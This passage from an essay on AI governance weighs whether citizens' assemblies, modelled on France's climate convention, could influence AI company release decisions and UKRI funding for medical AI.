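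Assemblies might still help one side of an argument inside a company. In France, officials at the environment ministry said the convention had helped them win disputes they would probably have lost to the economy ministry. Safety researchers could use an assembly's recommendation in the same way against managers who want an earlier release. But the French ministries were arguing while the press and the opposition watched, whereas employees argue in private and a chief executive can end the discussion without telling anyone it took place.

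This privacy also makes influence harder to trace. Pfeffer's team contacted more than 450 people to get evidence from 76, and could compare published policies from before and after each assembly. An AI company's drafts are usually secret, and its employees may not be free to discuss them. The team treated a government's claim to have followed a recommendation as very weak evidence, and by that standard most of what Meta has said about its forums would not count as influence. Dated plans from before the assembly would help, but an independent researcher would also need to question the staff who later revised them.

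The recommendations must also be precise enough to check. *Assessing the substantive outputs of deliberative minipublics* (2025) describes a classification that includes how easily anyone can tell whether a recommendation has been met. An outsider could check whether a laboratory let independent testers examine a model for 30 days before release, but not whether it made AI "trustworthy".

Slowness would be a problem for an assembly, as for a stage gate. The French convention began 22 months before the climate law passed, and in that time a laboratory may replace the model under discussion. It may also change its plans for other reasons, which makes it harder to know what it would have done without the assembly. Members would do better to recommend rules that outlast a particular model, such as rules on who can approve a training run and what evidence approval requires.

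Climate assemblies consistently recommended ambitious policies, but that pattern may not carry over to AI at all. Governments had already agreed to cut emissions, so researchers could judge a proposal's ambition by whether it went further than existing policy. AI has no such agreed direction, so someone who wants a new cancer tool within two years and someone who wants five years of safety tests could both call their proposal ambitious. An informed public may not always ask for stricter rules either. In Taiwan's deliberative poll, support for most forms of regulation fell slightly.

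UKRI is more like the public bodies in these studies than an AI company is. Its directors could set aside a fixed sum for medical AI and promise in advance to spend it on the group's priorities, unless they publish a reason not to. They could tell members what UKRI already plans to fund, so that the group doesn't spend time asking for it. Specialists could help members turn their proposals into a draft call for applications, as lawyers did in France. The group would meet again after the first grants to compare the spending with what it had asked for, while there was still money left to reallocate.
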